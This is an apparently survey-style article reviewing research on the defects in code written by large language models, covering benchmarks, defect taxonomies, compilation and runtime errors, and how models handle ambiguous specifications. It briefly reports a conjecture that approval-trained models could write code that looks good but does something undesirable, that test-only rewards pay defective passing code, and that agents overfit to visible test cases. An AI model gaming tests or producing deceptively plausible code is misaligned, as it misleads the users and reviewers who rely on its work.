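# Characteristic defect types in code generated by large language models

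## How models write code and what counts as a defect

Large language models are statistical models of text, trained on code as well as prose. They can write a line that completes what a programmer has begun, a function from a short description, or a change that spans a whole project. Much of this code works, but the rest fails in ways that recur across tasks and models. It may do something other than what the user asked for, mishandle an empty list or a zero, call a function that does not exist, repeat a common human mistake, or open a security hole. Counting these defects and comparing them with human ones requires knowing roughly how models generate code and what researchers judge it against.

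### From prompt to program

A model writes code one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model starts from a prompt, which for a single function is often a signature (the function's name and parameters) and a docstring (a plain-language description at the top of a Python function of what it does). The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, a sampling procedure picks one, and the model repeats the computation with the new token added to the text. This continues until a stopping rule ends it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced OpenAI's early code model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, cut the output off when, for instance, the model began another function or class.

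Nothing in this sampling loop runs the code or compares it with the request. Many recent models write out reasoning first, but the same loop produces that too. Because the sampling is partly random, the same prompt yields many different programs. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short problems with one attempt at each, and about 70% when it had a hundred attempts at each and only one had to be correct. So on many problems, the same model produced both correct and defective programs from the same prompt.

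### What training rewards

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. Much of the code in that text comes from public repositories. OpenAI gathered Python files for Codex from 54 million repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering. Training sets have since grown. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a recent model by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives a total of 28.5 trillion tokens of text and code, including about 10 million pairs of an issue report, which describes a problem in a project, and a pull request, which proposes a code change. Chen and colleagues observed that such a model generates code as similar as possible to its training data. That data includes careless code as well as careful code, because public repositories contain both.

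Human approval shapes the model further, often through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and makes high-scoring output more likely. For codex-1, the model behind a coding product that reuses the Codex name, OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) lists matching human style and pull request preferences among the aims of this training. Such approval depends on how the code reads. Chen and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that a highly capable future model trained on user approval might write code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something undesirable, though they had not observed this.

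A computer can also score code automatically by running it. In the training that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes, the model proposes a change to a project, and the environment compiles it and runs unit tests (checks on small pieces of a program) to determine the reward without a human annotator. *SWE-World* (2026) gives the standard rule, a reward of 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. The training tasks in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) include both tests that fail before the change and must pass after it, and tests that pass before the change and must still pass after it. GLM-5 trained on more than 10,000 software engineering environments.

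This reward favours code that passes the tests. Passing is nearly the same as being correct when the tests check the requirement thoroughly. With weaker tests, defective code that passes earns the same reward as correct code, and *CodeMidas* (2026) notes that reliable rewards depend on the tests.

### Completions and agents

In a single completion, the model receives the prompt, writes the code and stops. A coding agent runs the same kind of model inside a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes agents by their contact with a live environment, where they can change files, processes and configurations as part of their ordinary work. OpenAI's codex-1 agent runs tests, type checkers and linters (tools that flag suspicious or untidy code), and at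 launch it took between 1 and 30 minutes per task.

Whether a model can run its code affects which defects reach a reader. If a completion calls a function that does not exist, the call stays in the text, whereas an agent that runs the file gets an error message and can rewrite the line. But if the code computes a wrong total without producing an error, the agent has nothing to react to unless a test covers it. Agents therefore probably deliver fewer defects that stop a program and a larger share of defects that leave it running, though the size of this shift has to be measured. OpenAI still told users to review all of the agent's code by hand before using it.

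### Defect, failure, specification and test suite

A specification is any statement of what the code should do, such as a prompt, a docstring, an issue report or a formal description. A defect is a flaw that makes code depart from its specification. A failure is the visible wrong behaviour that a defect causes when the code runs on some input. A test suite is a set of inputs and expected outputs that researchers run the code against to judge whether it is correct.

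*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a defect that causes a failure only on some inputs. The task is to take two lists and return the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a function that finds the shared elements, sorts them and then, in its last line, passes the sorted list through a set. A Python set does not preserve order, so the last line can undo the sorting. In one of the original tests, the lists are 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, and the correct result is 2, 3. The function returns this result because small whole numbers often come out of a set in ascending order. It also passes the rest of the original tests. When both lists are 6, 8, 1, however, it returns the numbers in the wrong order.

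The specification can be at fault too. Liu and colleagues point out that benchmark docstrings are often vague about which inputs a function must accept, or what it should do with an invalid one. Two programs may then both match the docstring while only one passes the tests. Calling the other defective is a judgment about the specification as much as about the code.

Automatic tools see only part of this:

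- A compiler observes whether the text obeys the rules of the language, including, in many languages, whether names and types fit together.
- A test suite observes what the code does on the inputs in the suite.
- Static analysis observes patterns in the code and the routes that data can take through it, without running anything, and reports each suspicious place as a finding, which may or may not be a real defect.

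The faulty sorting function is valid Python and passed its original tests.

### Two kinds of benchmark

Much of the evidence on defects in model-written code comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks test writing single functions, and others test repairing existing projects.

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, is the best-known set of single functions. Its makers wrote the 164 problems by hand, because GitHub already held solutions to problems from many other sources. Each problem has a signature, a docstring, a reference solution and on average 7.7 tests, and a program counts as correct if it passes them. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes. To estimate it for one problem, researchers draw n samples, count the c that pass, and compute

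pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average over all problems. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. A larger k hides defective programs: if 20 of 200 samples pass, pass@1 is 10% but pass@10 is about 66%, although nine programs in ten are still wrong. For the study of defects, pass@1 is the more useful figure.

HumanEval scores have since risen from single digits to over 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), so current models no longer make most of the mistakes that early models made on it. Its functions are also simpler than most real ones because they need only the language and its standard library. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *CoderEval* that more than 70% of functions in popular Java and Python projects depend on something else. Their benchmark takes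 230 Python and 230 Java functions from real projects and sorts them into six levels by what they need: only the language itself, the standard library, a public third-party library, the same class, the same file, or another file in the project.

The ChatGPT model of 2023 reached a pass@1 of 35.9% on the Python functions that needed nothing beyond the standard library and 15.5% on the rest. Part of that gap arose because the prompts contained the docstring, name and signature but not the surrounding code that the function had to use.

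*SWE-bench* (2023) moved the task to whole projects. It has 2,294 problems from 12 Python repositories, each built from a real issue report and the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the issue report and the repository as it stood before the repair, and must produce a code change without being given the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair, while regression tests check that everything else still works. Claude 2, the best model in the original evaluation, solved 1.96% of the problems.

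OpenAI later had experts review 1,699 of these problems for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, with three experts reviewing each problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced the resulting subset of 500 problems. SWE-bench's leaderboard for this subset includes systems ranging from a simple loop around one model to those that make several attempts and review them, so a score or defect count reflects the whole system, not just the model.

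By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting results on the benchmark. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of them. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue report never mentions, so they reject a correct repair that uses another name. This is the reverse of the sorting example, because the test fails although the code has no defect. The faulty problems number about 82 of the benchmark's 500, but the 59.4% rate cannot be applied to the full set because the audit selected difficult cases.

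Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, which suggests that the material was in its training data. Unfair tests inflate the number of apparent defects, while remembered answers and tests too weak to catch a wrong fix reduce it. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A study that uses it to describe defects needs someone to read the code, because a failed test does not prove that there is a defect.

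### What "characteristic" can mean

People who call a defect type characteristic of language models may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Calling a defect type characteristic of model-written code may mean that it occurs more often there than in human-written code. To show this, a study needs to compare code that people and models wrote for comparable tasks, and count defects the same way in both. The result can also depend on whether defects are counted per task or per line, since a model that writes twice as many lines as a person for the same task can have more defects per task but fewer per line.

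Calling a defect characteristic of models may mean that people rarely produce defects of that type at all. Chen and colleagues made such a claim about Codex. They built docstrings by chaining simple steps, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character, and found that each additional step cut the pass rate by roughly a factor of two to three. They called this "uncharacteristic of a human programmer", reasoning that someone who can implement two steps should be able to implement any number. They measured the decline on a 2021 model but did not give programmers the same exercises, so the contrast with people is an expectation. Finished human code would be an imperfect comparison, because programmers remove many mistakes before anyone else sees the file.

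"Characteristic" can also refer to origin, meaning that researchers can trace the defect type to how developers train models or how people use them. The best evidence for this is an experiment that changes the suspected cause. Chen and colleagues put subtle defects into the example code in the prompt, and Codex wrote worse code than it otherwise did, even when instructed to write correct code.

A defect can be characteristic of models in its frequency, its form or its cause, and evidence for one of these does not establish the others. If models omitted the check for an empty list twice as often as people do, the defect would still be a common human one, and the higher rate might only reflect that the study compared the model's first output with the programmer's finished work. A defect that no programmer would recognise may be too rare in model programs for any study to show a difference in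 rate, and its strangeness is not evidence of any particular cause. A defect that a model copies from a widespread mistake in public code has a clear origin in training, but its form is entirely human and its rate could be lower than the human one.

Reviewers can use the frequency of defects to decide where to spend time. The kinds of defects affect whether experience with other people's code is good preparation for reviewing generated code. Developers who want to remove a defect type by changing the training data or the reward need to know what causes it.

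## Classifications of defects built from failed solutions

To learn which defects models produce and how often, several research groups have collected model-written programs that failed and sorted them into types. Their lists of types overlap, but the groups sorted the programs by different properties and counted different things, which limits how far their percentages can be combined.

### How researchers build the categories

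The usual method is open coding. Two people independently label the same failing programs, inventing labels as needed instead of using a preset list. They then compare their labels, merge those that mean the same thing and settle disagreements, often with a third person to break ties. They repeat this on new programs until no new category appears.

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Python functions from CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real projects. The models CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex had each written ten versions of every function from its docstring. The researchers left out functions that need other code from the same project, because the docstring might not contain enough information for even a programmer to write them. They sampled 333 of the 1,997 failing programs that remained.

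Two of the authors labelled 33 programs in a pilot and defined eight categories. They then labelled the other 300 in batches of 50. The first two batches each added a category, and the last four added none. The work took about 108 person-hours. According to the paper, the two labellers agreed on 78.2% of the programs before any discussion, but its batch-by-batch counts add up to 258 of 333, or 77.5%. Agreement ranged from 68% to 86% across batches. The researchers did not compute a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, because the labellers had no fixed list of categories and could give a program several labels.

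Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, measured agreement between labellers while classifying 557 wrong solutions to HumanEval problems from six models. Four people first applied a draft list of error categories to ten programs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was only 0.37 for what an error means and 0.32 for where in the code it sits. The draft lacked categories that the programs required. After the team revised it, the two people who labelled the remaining programs reached 0.91 on both. Trained labellers can therefore apply a finished list consistently, but a different team starting from scratch might still classify the same programs differently.

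Labellers also need a correct program to compare the wrong one with. The benchmark's reference solution often uses a different algorithm from the model's, so almost every line of the model's program can look wrong beside it. Wang and colleagues therefore debugged each program by hand, keeping to the model's approach. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, used an automatic repair tool that makes small changes until the tests pass. In 99% of cases, the repaired program was closer to the model's original than the reference solution was.

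### Ten patterns in 333 programs

The finished list of Tambon and colleagues has ten categories, shown here under their original names.

| Pattern | What the label means | All three models | Codex only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The code does something other than what the docstring describes | 20.77% | 15.03% |
| Missing Corner Case | The code works except on certain unusual inputs | 15.27% | 23.53% |
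| Silly Mistake | The code contains something pointless, such as an if/else with identical branches | 9.57% | 7.84% |
| Hallucinated Object | The code uses a function or other object that nothing defines | 9.57% | 10.46% |
| Incomplete Generation | The function is empty or stops partway | 9.57% | 9.80% |
| Wrong Attribute | The code uses an attribute that the object or module lacks | 8.55% | 8.50% |
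| Non-Prompted Consideration | An unrequested step causes a failure, such as sorting a list of command-line flags | 8.15% | 11.76% |
| Prompt-biased Code | The code follows an example or term in the prompt too closely and fails on other inputs | 6.52% | 7.19% |
| Syntax Error | The code breaks the rules of the language | 6.11% | 3.27% |
| Wrong Input Type | A correct call receives a value of the wrong type | 5.91% | 2.61% |

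These figures must be shares of labels, not shares of the faulty programs as the paper describes them, because each column adds up to 100% even though about 38% of the programs have more than one label. Misinterpretation makes up a fifth of the labels and therefore occurs in about three programs in ten.

The mix of defects differs between models. The most common defect in code from Codex, the strongest of the three, was a missed edge case. CodeGen's most common defect was a misread docstring, and it also had the largest shares of silly mistakes (14.72%) and unfinished functions (13.71%). Missed edge cases made up only 5.58% of its labels. A program has to be nearly right for a missed edge case to be its only defect, so a high share of this label can be a sign of a better model.

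Some labels cover more than defects. Tambon and colleagues note that a silly mistake may be harmless by itself. A misinterpretation can also originate in the specification. For one task, every failing program in the sample was labeled a misinterpretation, although the docstring did not accurately describe what the reference solution and tests required.

In a survey for the same study, 34 practitioners and researchers reported how often they encountered each pattern. Their answers correlated moderately with the patterns' shares for Codex (0.47), weakly with those for PanGu-Coder (0.28) and slightly negatively with those for CodeGen (−0.18). Most respondents used ChatGPT, so a closer match with Codex is plausible, but a correlation of 0.47 across only ten categories is weak evidence for it.

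### One defect under several schemes

Wang and colleagues found 19 programs that passed every HumanEval test and were still wrong. One of them, generated by GPT-3.5, was supposed to convert a number to another base and return the result as text. Its loop runs while the number is greater than zero and adds one digit per pass. If the number is zero, the loop never starts, and the function returns an empty string instead of "0".

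In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) sort defects into three main types by symptom. A syntax defect stops Python from reading the program, a runtime defect makes it crash, and a functional defect lets it run and produce the wrong result. The base conversion has a functional defect, provided that a test includes zero. Twenty-two people with a software engineering background drew up twelve narrower types within these three and assigned defects to them by hand. The base conversion's missing check for an edge case falls under the narrower type "misunderstanding and logic error".

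Wang and colleagues label each error with one of 14 locations and one of 13 meanings. They classify the meaning of this error as an incorrect condition. Its location could be the loop, whose condition excludes zero, or the missing lines that should handle zero before the loop begins. Across the six models, more than 40% of the location labels were for whole blocks of code that were wrong or missing. An error's location is a poor guide to the repair needed. For example, two of the programs have an error in the arguments of a function call. Correcting SantaCoder's program means replacing the number 97 with 26, while CodeGen's lacks an entire sorting rule.

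Chen, Yu and colleagues collected the wrong programs that GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote for 2,268 Python and Java problems. They set aside those that did not compile, sorted the errors in the rest into 17 types, and then looked for the causes. The most frequent types were a condition that does not match the task (15.65%), a missing condition (14.24%), incorrect mathematics (14.24%) and misuse of a library function (10.80%). The error in the base conversion is a missing condition.

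To test a suspected cause, the researchers changed the relevant part of the prompt and had the model try again. If the new program passed all the tests, they considered the cause confirmed. One task asked whether two words "have the same characters", and the model compared how often each letter occurred. The intended question was whether the words use the same set of letters, so the researchers reworded the prompt to say that. In other cases they moved an overlooked requirement to a different place in the prompt or added examples. They suspected faulty knowledge from training when a model used a function correctly in one language but misused a function of the same name that behaves differently in another. For instance, a model passed a regular expression to Python's string method `split`, which treats it as literal text, while Java's `split` interprets it as a pattern.

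The study identified six causes and attributed 56.19% of cases to the most common, a misleading specification. If an added example with zero led GPT-3.5 to a correct base conversion, this method would attribute the defect to the examples in the prompt. Such a result shows that the output depended on the prompt, but not necessarily that the original prompt was at fault, since extra help can also make up for a weakness in the model.

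In some of the study's examples, it is hard to tell whether the model lacked knowledge or the request was unclear. One task is to compute the standard deviation of some data, and the model divides by the number of values instead of one less than that number. Chen, Yu and colleagues label this incorrect mathematical knowledge. But both formulas are standard, one for a whole population and the other for a sample, and the task description does not specify which to use.

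The same missing zero can therefore count as a functional defect, an incorrect condition, a missing condition or, in the list of ten patterns, a missing corner case. The percentages also have different bases. Tambon and colleagues divide by the number of labels, whereas Dou and colleagues divide by all tasks, including those that the model solved. Chen, Yu and colleagues exclude programs that do not compile. The 15.27% for missing corner cases in one study and the 14.24% for missing conditions in another are shares of different totals, under labels that only partly overlap, so their similarity does not confirm either result.

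### Crashes that hide wrong logic

Dou and colleagues classify defects by symptom. They check for syntax defects first, then runtime defects, then functional ones, and assign each program to the first category that applies. A program that crashes therefore never counts as functionally wrong, even if its logic is also faulty.

One study tested seven models released between December 2023 and April 2024 on 1,164 short exercises and contest problems. Functional defects were the most common type in almost all cases. On APPS+, the hardest of the three benchmarks, GPT-4 produced syntax defects on 1.2% of tasks, runtime defects on 7.2% and functional defects on 39.3%.

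The researchers then built a benchmark from 140 functions in GitHub projects created in 2024. They wrote new docstrings and tests, and removed functions that resembled code in known training collections. Runtime defects were much more common than on APPS+. Claude-3's rate rose from 7.7% of tasks to 22.1%, and Llama-3's from 16.8% to 37.9%. Claude-3 solved a similar share of both benchmarks (45.7% and 43.2%), so greater difficulty alone does not explain the increase. Wrong arguments accounted for much of it, because functions in real projects take more complicated inputs, such as arrays whose dimensions must match. Only StarCoder-2 showed no increase. It had already produced wrong arguments on 37.7% of APPS+ tasks, typically by omitting a required one.

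GPT-4 had the highest share of functional defects on the new benchmark (37.1%), although it solved more tasks than any other model except Claude-3. Fewer of its programs crashed, so the tests exposed more of its faulty logic.

Compilers and crash messages let researchers study defects on a much larger scale. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) analysed 86,726 failing programs, of which 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 crashed during testing. Seven models wrote the programs for 1,651 contest-style problems in C++, C, Java and Rust. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash are proprietary, while GPT-oss:120b, DeepSeek-Coder-v2 and three Qwen2.5 models are open.

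The researchers adapted an existing list of error types. They decided against Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), an older scheme for human-written software that sorts defects by the kind of correction they need, partly because it does not treat compilation errors as a separate outcome. They used GPT-4.1-mini to label the 86,726 programs because there were too many to label by hand. On 600 programs that two people had also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs exactly in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the kind of error. When Dou and colleagues had GPT-4 assign their twelve types, it matched only 35.7% of the checked labels. The tasks and models differ, and an error message gives a classifier much more information than a wrong result does.

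With ordinary prompting, the two commonest types in each language were these:

| Language | Compilation errors | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | Missing import (57%), incompatible types (20%) | Access outside an array or other structure (60%), running out of memory (11%) |
| C | Missing import (36%), incompatible types (22%) | Access outside an array or other structure (51%), running out of memory (32%) |
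| Java | Incompatible types (43%), no public class (16%) | Access outside an array or other structure (46%), mishandled input (26%) |
| Rust | Incompatible types (43%), missing import (21%) | Numeric overflow (44%), access outside an array or other structure (28%) |

A missing import means the program uses part of a library without the line that makes the library available. C and C++ require such a line even for printing text, whereas Java and Rust load common features automatically. Rust also strictly limits which parts of a program may use a piece of data, and violations of these limits caused another 17% of its compilation errors.

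Some of the differences between languages arise because a mistake that stops a program in one language may go undetected in another. Numeric overflow occurs when a result is too large for its type. Rust's debug mode stops the program when this happens, but C, C++ and Java usually continue with a wrong number, so Rust's 44% is not evidence that models make more arithmetic mistakes in Rust. Common reading functions in C and C++ skip blank space and empty lines, so a program that assumes the wrong input format may continue and print a wrong answer where the Java version would crash.

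Nogueira and colleagues excluded programs that ran to the end but printed a wrong answer, along with programs that took too long, because judging them requires working out what each program was meant to do. They acknowledge that this underrepresents logic errors. The study can therefore show which crashes and compilation errors are common, but not how common they are compared with wrong answers.

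The paper's feedback experiment gives some indication of the defects behind the visible errors. After a failed attempt, the models received feedback and could try up to two more times. Missing-import errors remained in 19.6% of cases. In 68.0%, the error disappeared but the program still failed its tests, and in 12.4% the program became correct. About 85% of the programs that lost the import error were therefore still wrong, either because they already contained another defect or because the correction introduced one. The paper describes missing imports as errors that feedback resolves reliably, but removing the error message seldom made the program correct.

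Other compilation errors followed the same pattern, and the named types were fully corrected in 5.3% to 15.4% of cases. Undeclared variables had the lowest rate, perhaps because the correction depends on how the rest of the program uses the variable. Runtime errors were even harder to correct. Feedback led to a correct program in less than 10% of cases for every type, and in more than half of cases the program still crashed or no longer compiled.

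Dou and colleagues found a similar limit when GPT-4 criticised and rewrote its own failing programs using error messages and the researchers' list of defect types. It corrected 29 of 120 programs in the first round and 6 of the remaining 91 in the second. It corrected all the syntax defects in the first round. It corrected 23% of the functional defects in the first round and 3% in the second, when the only feedback was that the program did the wrong thing.

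### Which categories have shrunk

Defects that prevent code from parsing or compiling have declined most clearly. Syntax errors made up 9.14% of the labels for CodeGen and 3.27% of those for Codex. In tests by Dou and colleagues, GPT-4 produced syntax errors on at most 1.2% of tasks in each of three established benchmarks, but on 5.7% of tasks in their new one. Chen, Yu and colleagues excluded only 27 programs for failing to compile.

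Meaningless code has also become rare. Wang and colleagues found that it made up 7% to 25% of the wrong solutions from the four weaker models and none of those from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. However, their GPT-4 sample contains only 18 wrong solutions, so a category may be missing from it by chance.

The frequency of missing imports depends more on the particular model than on its general strength. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, each model wrote five solutions per problem, or 8,255 programs in each language. In C++, GPT-oss:120b left out an import once, while Gemini-2.0-Flash did so 532 times. These omissions made up 93.2% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's compilation errors, although it made fewer compilation errors overall than any of the four smaller models.

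Shares can be misleading because a category's share grows when other categories shrink. Access outside an array or similar structure made up about 40% to 50% of Java runtime errors for every model, but the number of these errors fell from 460 for the general-purpose Qwen model to 55 for GPT-oss:120b. But GPT-4.1-mini produced more recursion errors, in which a function calls itself too many times, than the smallest Qwen model did (103 versus 72). Stronger models may attempt recursive solutions more often, or their programs may run long enough to reach the error.

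Many of the remaining defects involve conditions, edge cases and logic. A revised version of *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviews 126 studies from January 2020 to June 2026, and its findings are compatible with this. The studies most often reported functional defects and defects that affect stability, and they attributed a substantial proportion to hallucination. But the number of studies that report a category of defect depends on what researchers looked for as well as on what models wrote, and many of the studies concern models that developers have since replaced.

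The detailed classifications are also based on older models. The ten patterns come from models of 2021 and 2022, and the two-label scheme of Wang and colleagues comes from models released between March 2022 and May 2023. Chen, Yu and colleagues used a GPT-4 version from January 2024 and a Qwen model from later that year. The 2026 study of compilation and runtime errors includes no model newer than 2025, and Nogueira and colleagues state that they did not include the most recent ones. The categories may still be useful for sorting the defects of current models, but the percentages describe older systems.

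All five classifications also cover only single functions or short stand-alone programs, not the changes coding agents make to whole projects.

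## Misread specifications and unrequested behaviour

A program can run without errors and still do something the user did not ask for. Three of the ten patterns that Tambon and colleagues defined cover such defects: solving a different problem from the one stated (misinterpretation), adding behaviour nobody requested (non-prompted consideration) and copying an example in the prompt too literally (prompt-biased code).

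In one misinterpreted task, a function should convert a number to text using a given alphabet of digits. With the alphabet 0 and 1, the number 5 should become "101". PanGu-Coder instead wrote a single line that looks up one digit, returning the item at position `number` in the alphabet. The program crashes for the number 5 because this alphabet has no item at that position.

In the example of the prompt-biased type, the task is to list each corner of a polygon with its two neighbours. The docstring gives the result for a four-cornered polygon ABCD as DAB, ABC, BCD and CDA. Codex wrote out exactly four triples, so for a pentagon ABCDE its function returns CDA instead of CDE and omits DEA. For a triangle, it crashes.

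The types need different repairs. The number conversion needs a new algorithm, and the polygon function needs a loop in place of its four fixed triples. To remove unrequested behaviour, a programmer only has to delete the extra step.

Practitioners surveyed by Tambon and colleagues reported encountering prompt-biased code more often than its share of the sample would suggest, perhaps because the benchmark's docstrings seldom contain an example to copy. Current coding agents make a similar mistake on larger tasks. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents from a requirement document and some visible cases, then tested those agents on hidden cases. One recurring failure was that the coding agents fitted their work to the visible cases.

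### A parser's flags in alphabetical order

The main example of unrequested behaviour uses argparse, Python's standard module for reading command-line options. The docstring describes a function that returns a parser's flags (options such as `--verbose`) as a space-separated string. Codex's function collects the flags in the order the parser stores them, but its last line sorts them before joining.

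Suppose a programmer defines `--verbose` first and `--alpha` second. By default, argparse has already added a help flag, which the function lists as `-h`. The results are:

- without the sort: `-h --verbose --alpha`
- with the sort: `--alpha --verbose -h`

The help flag moves to the end because Python sorts hyphens before letters. The string contains the same flags, but it fails a test that expects them in their original order.

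The extra sort discards the original order, which the programmer may have chosen for a reason, such as putting the most important options first. It looks like good practice because sorted output stays the same when someone rearranges the definitions, and people can search an alphabetical list more easily.

The sort may not be a defect, since the docstring does not mention order. Tambon and colleagues write that a human developer would rarely add such a step, but they did not measure how often people do. Deleting the sort would not fully repair the function, because it also omits the longer spelling `--help` and crashes if the parser has an argument without a flag, such as a file name.

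### Why models fill gaps

Most prompts leave some details unspecified, and the model is likely to fill them in the way similar training code usually does, whether or not that suits the user. This explanation follows from how models generate text, but Tambon and colleagues did not test it on the `sorted` call.

Codex also had no practical way to get clarification, because it could only continue the text it received. Chat models and agents can reply with a question, but training that rewards only passing tests does not directly reward doing so.

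If models fill gaps by sampling from several plausible continuations, repeated attempts at an unclear prompt should differ more often than repeated attempts at a clear one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, tested this with 1,304 Python tasks that a language model had reworded to be ambiguous. One reworded docstring describes a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list and keeps the remaining elements in order. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, the function could return 1, 3, 5 by dropping every repeated number, or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by keeping one copy of each.

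The researchers generated five programs per prompt and measured the percentage of pairs that differed on at least one test. On tasks from HumanEval, rewording the prompts raised this rate from 14.09% to 28.29% for GPT-4 and from 6.83% to 17.45% for DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary mistakes also make programs disagree, so the rate is above zero even for clear prompts. The increase is what one would expect if the models filled the same gap in a prompt differently on different attempts, though these models date from 2023 and 2024.

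### How often models ask

Several experiments have tested whether models ask about requirements that have been removed or made unclear. In *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) rewrote the HumanEval problems by hand to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, and told models to return either code or clarifying questions. More than 60% of the responses contained code. ChatGPT 3.5 replied without code less than 20% of the time, and DeepSeek Chat had the highest rate of replies without code, at 37.93%.

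Some of those models were right not to ask for clarification. One original docstring specifies a list "with elements incremented by 1". The ambiguous version changes this to "by a number" but keeps an example in which 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4, so the model can infer the missing number. Wu and Fard noticed this problem and often added a wrong alternative to the ambiguous versions, such as "descendingly or ascendingly" for a sort. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) later corrected problems in the set that still gave models too little reason to ask.

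For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 419 tasks from recent programming problems, deleting from each one to three details that could not be reliably inferred from the rest of the prompt. The model could ask one question per round and received the missing information if its question addressed it. The tasks required 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 per task and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions did not concern the deleted details.

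GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the tasks with complete prompts and 41.1% with incomplete ones, even though it could ask for the missing information. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason before answering slightly reduced the number of questions it asked, to 0.24 per task.

Newer models have the same weakness. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave them the same tasks and allowed up to five questions. Their questions covered 15.12% of the missing details for GPT-5.5, 15.98% for Grok 4.5 and 31.75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ran at low reasoning effort, so they may do better at higher settings.

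Some methods look for gaps by running code. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) samples several programs from one prompt, runs them on the same inputs and generates questions from the differences in their outputs. But outputs can also differ because one program contains an ordinary mistake. CONTRA therefore starts from a possible question and two plausible answers to it. For the list with duplicates, the answers would be to drop repeated numbers entirely or to keep one copy of each. The model writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. CONTRA keeps the question if, on some input, at least two of the three programs for each answer produce the same output, and that output differs between the two answers.

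With GPT-5.5, CONTRA's questions covered 36.72% of the missing details, compared with 28.51% for ClarifyGPT's. About half of CONTRA's questions addressed a real gap that no earlier question had covered, compared with only a fifth of ClarifyGPT's.

Coding agents can find some missing information in the project itself. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the issue reports in SWE-bench Verified, removing much of the detail, including code snippets and error messages. Agents given no instructions about asking questions almost never asked any, even when a great deal was missing. The researchers then gave agents either the full or the shortened report, with varying encouragement to ask. In the table, "missed" is the share of shortened reports on which the agent asked nothing, and "needless" is the share of full reports on which it asked anyway.

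| Model | Told it may ask: missed | Told it may ask: needless | Told asking is critical: missed | Told asking is critical: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

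Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved at both when strongly encouraged. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, DeepSeek-v2 asked less than before, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Changing the prompt's wording is therefore an unreliable remedy. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a smaller study of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, also found that coding agents had interpretation failures that prompt changes did not fix.

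Models also struggle to recognise ambiguity when asked to look for it. Yang and colleagues asked models whether each docstring was ambiguous, without requesting any code. Claude 3.5 flagged nearly all the ambiguous ones, but about half of the docstrings it flagged were clear. Half the docstrings in each comparison were ambiguous, so a model that flagged every docstring would have done about as well.

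Asking the user helps when the user has the answer. When its instructions required it to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. Part of this improvement may have come from information beyond the original report, because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing. However, Claude Sonnet 4 asked for file locations on only about 12% of issues. It usually explored the project first and then asked about what it could not find.

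### Is the prompt or the model at fault?

Many of these defects may be faults in the specification. Two competent programmers could read the docstring about duplicates differently without either making a programming mistake. Yang and colleagues nevertheless scored both readings with the original task's tests, which accept only one.

A requirement can also be missing. Another of their reworded docstrings specifies "the product of the digits" of a number. The intended function multiplies only the odd digits, so for 3526 it returns 15 instead of the obvious answer, 180. No reader could work this out from the docstring, and few would have reason to ask.

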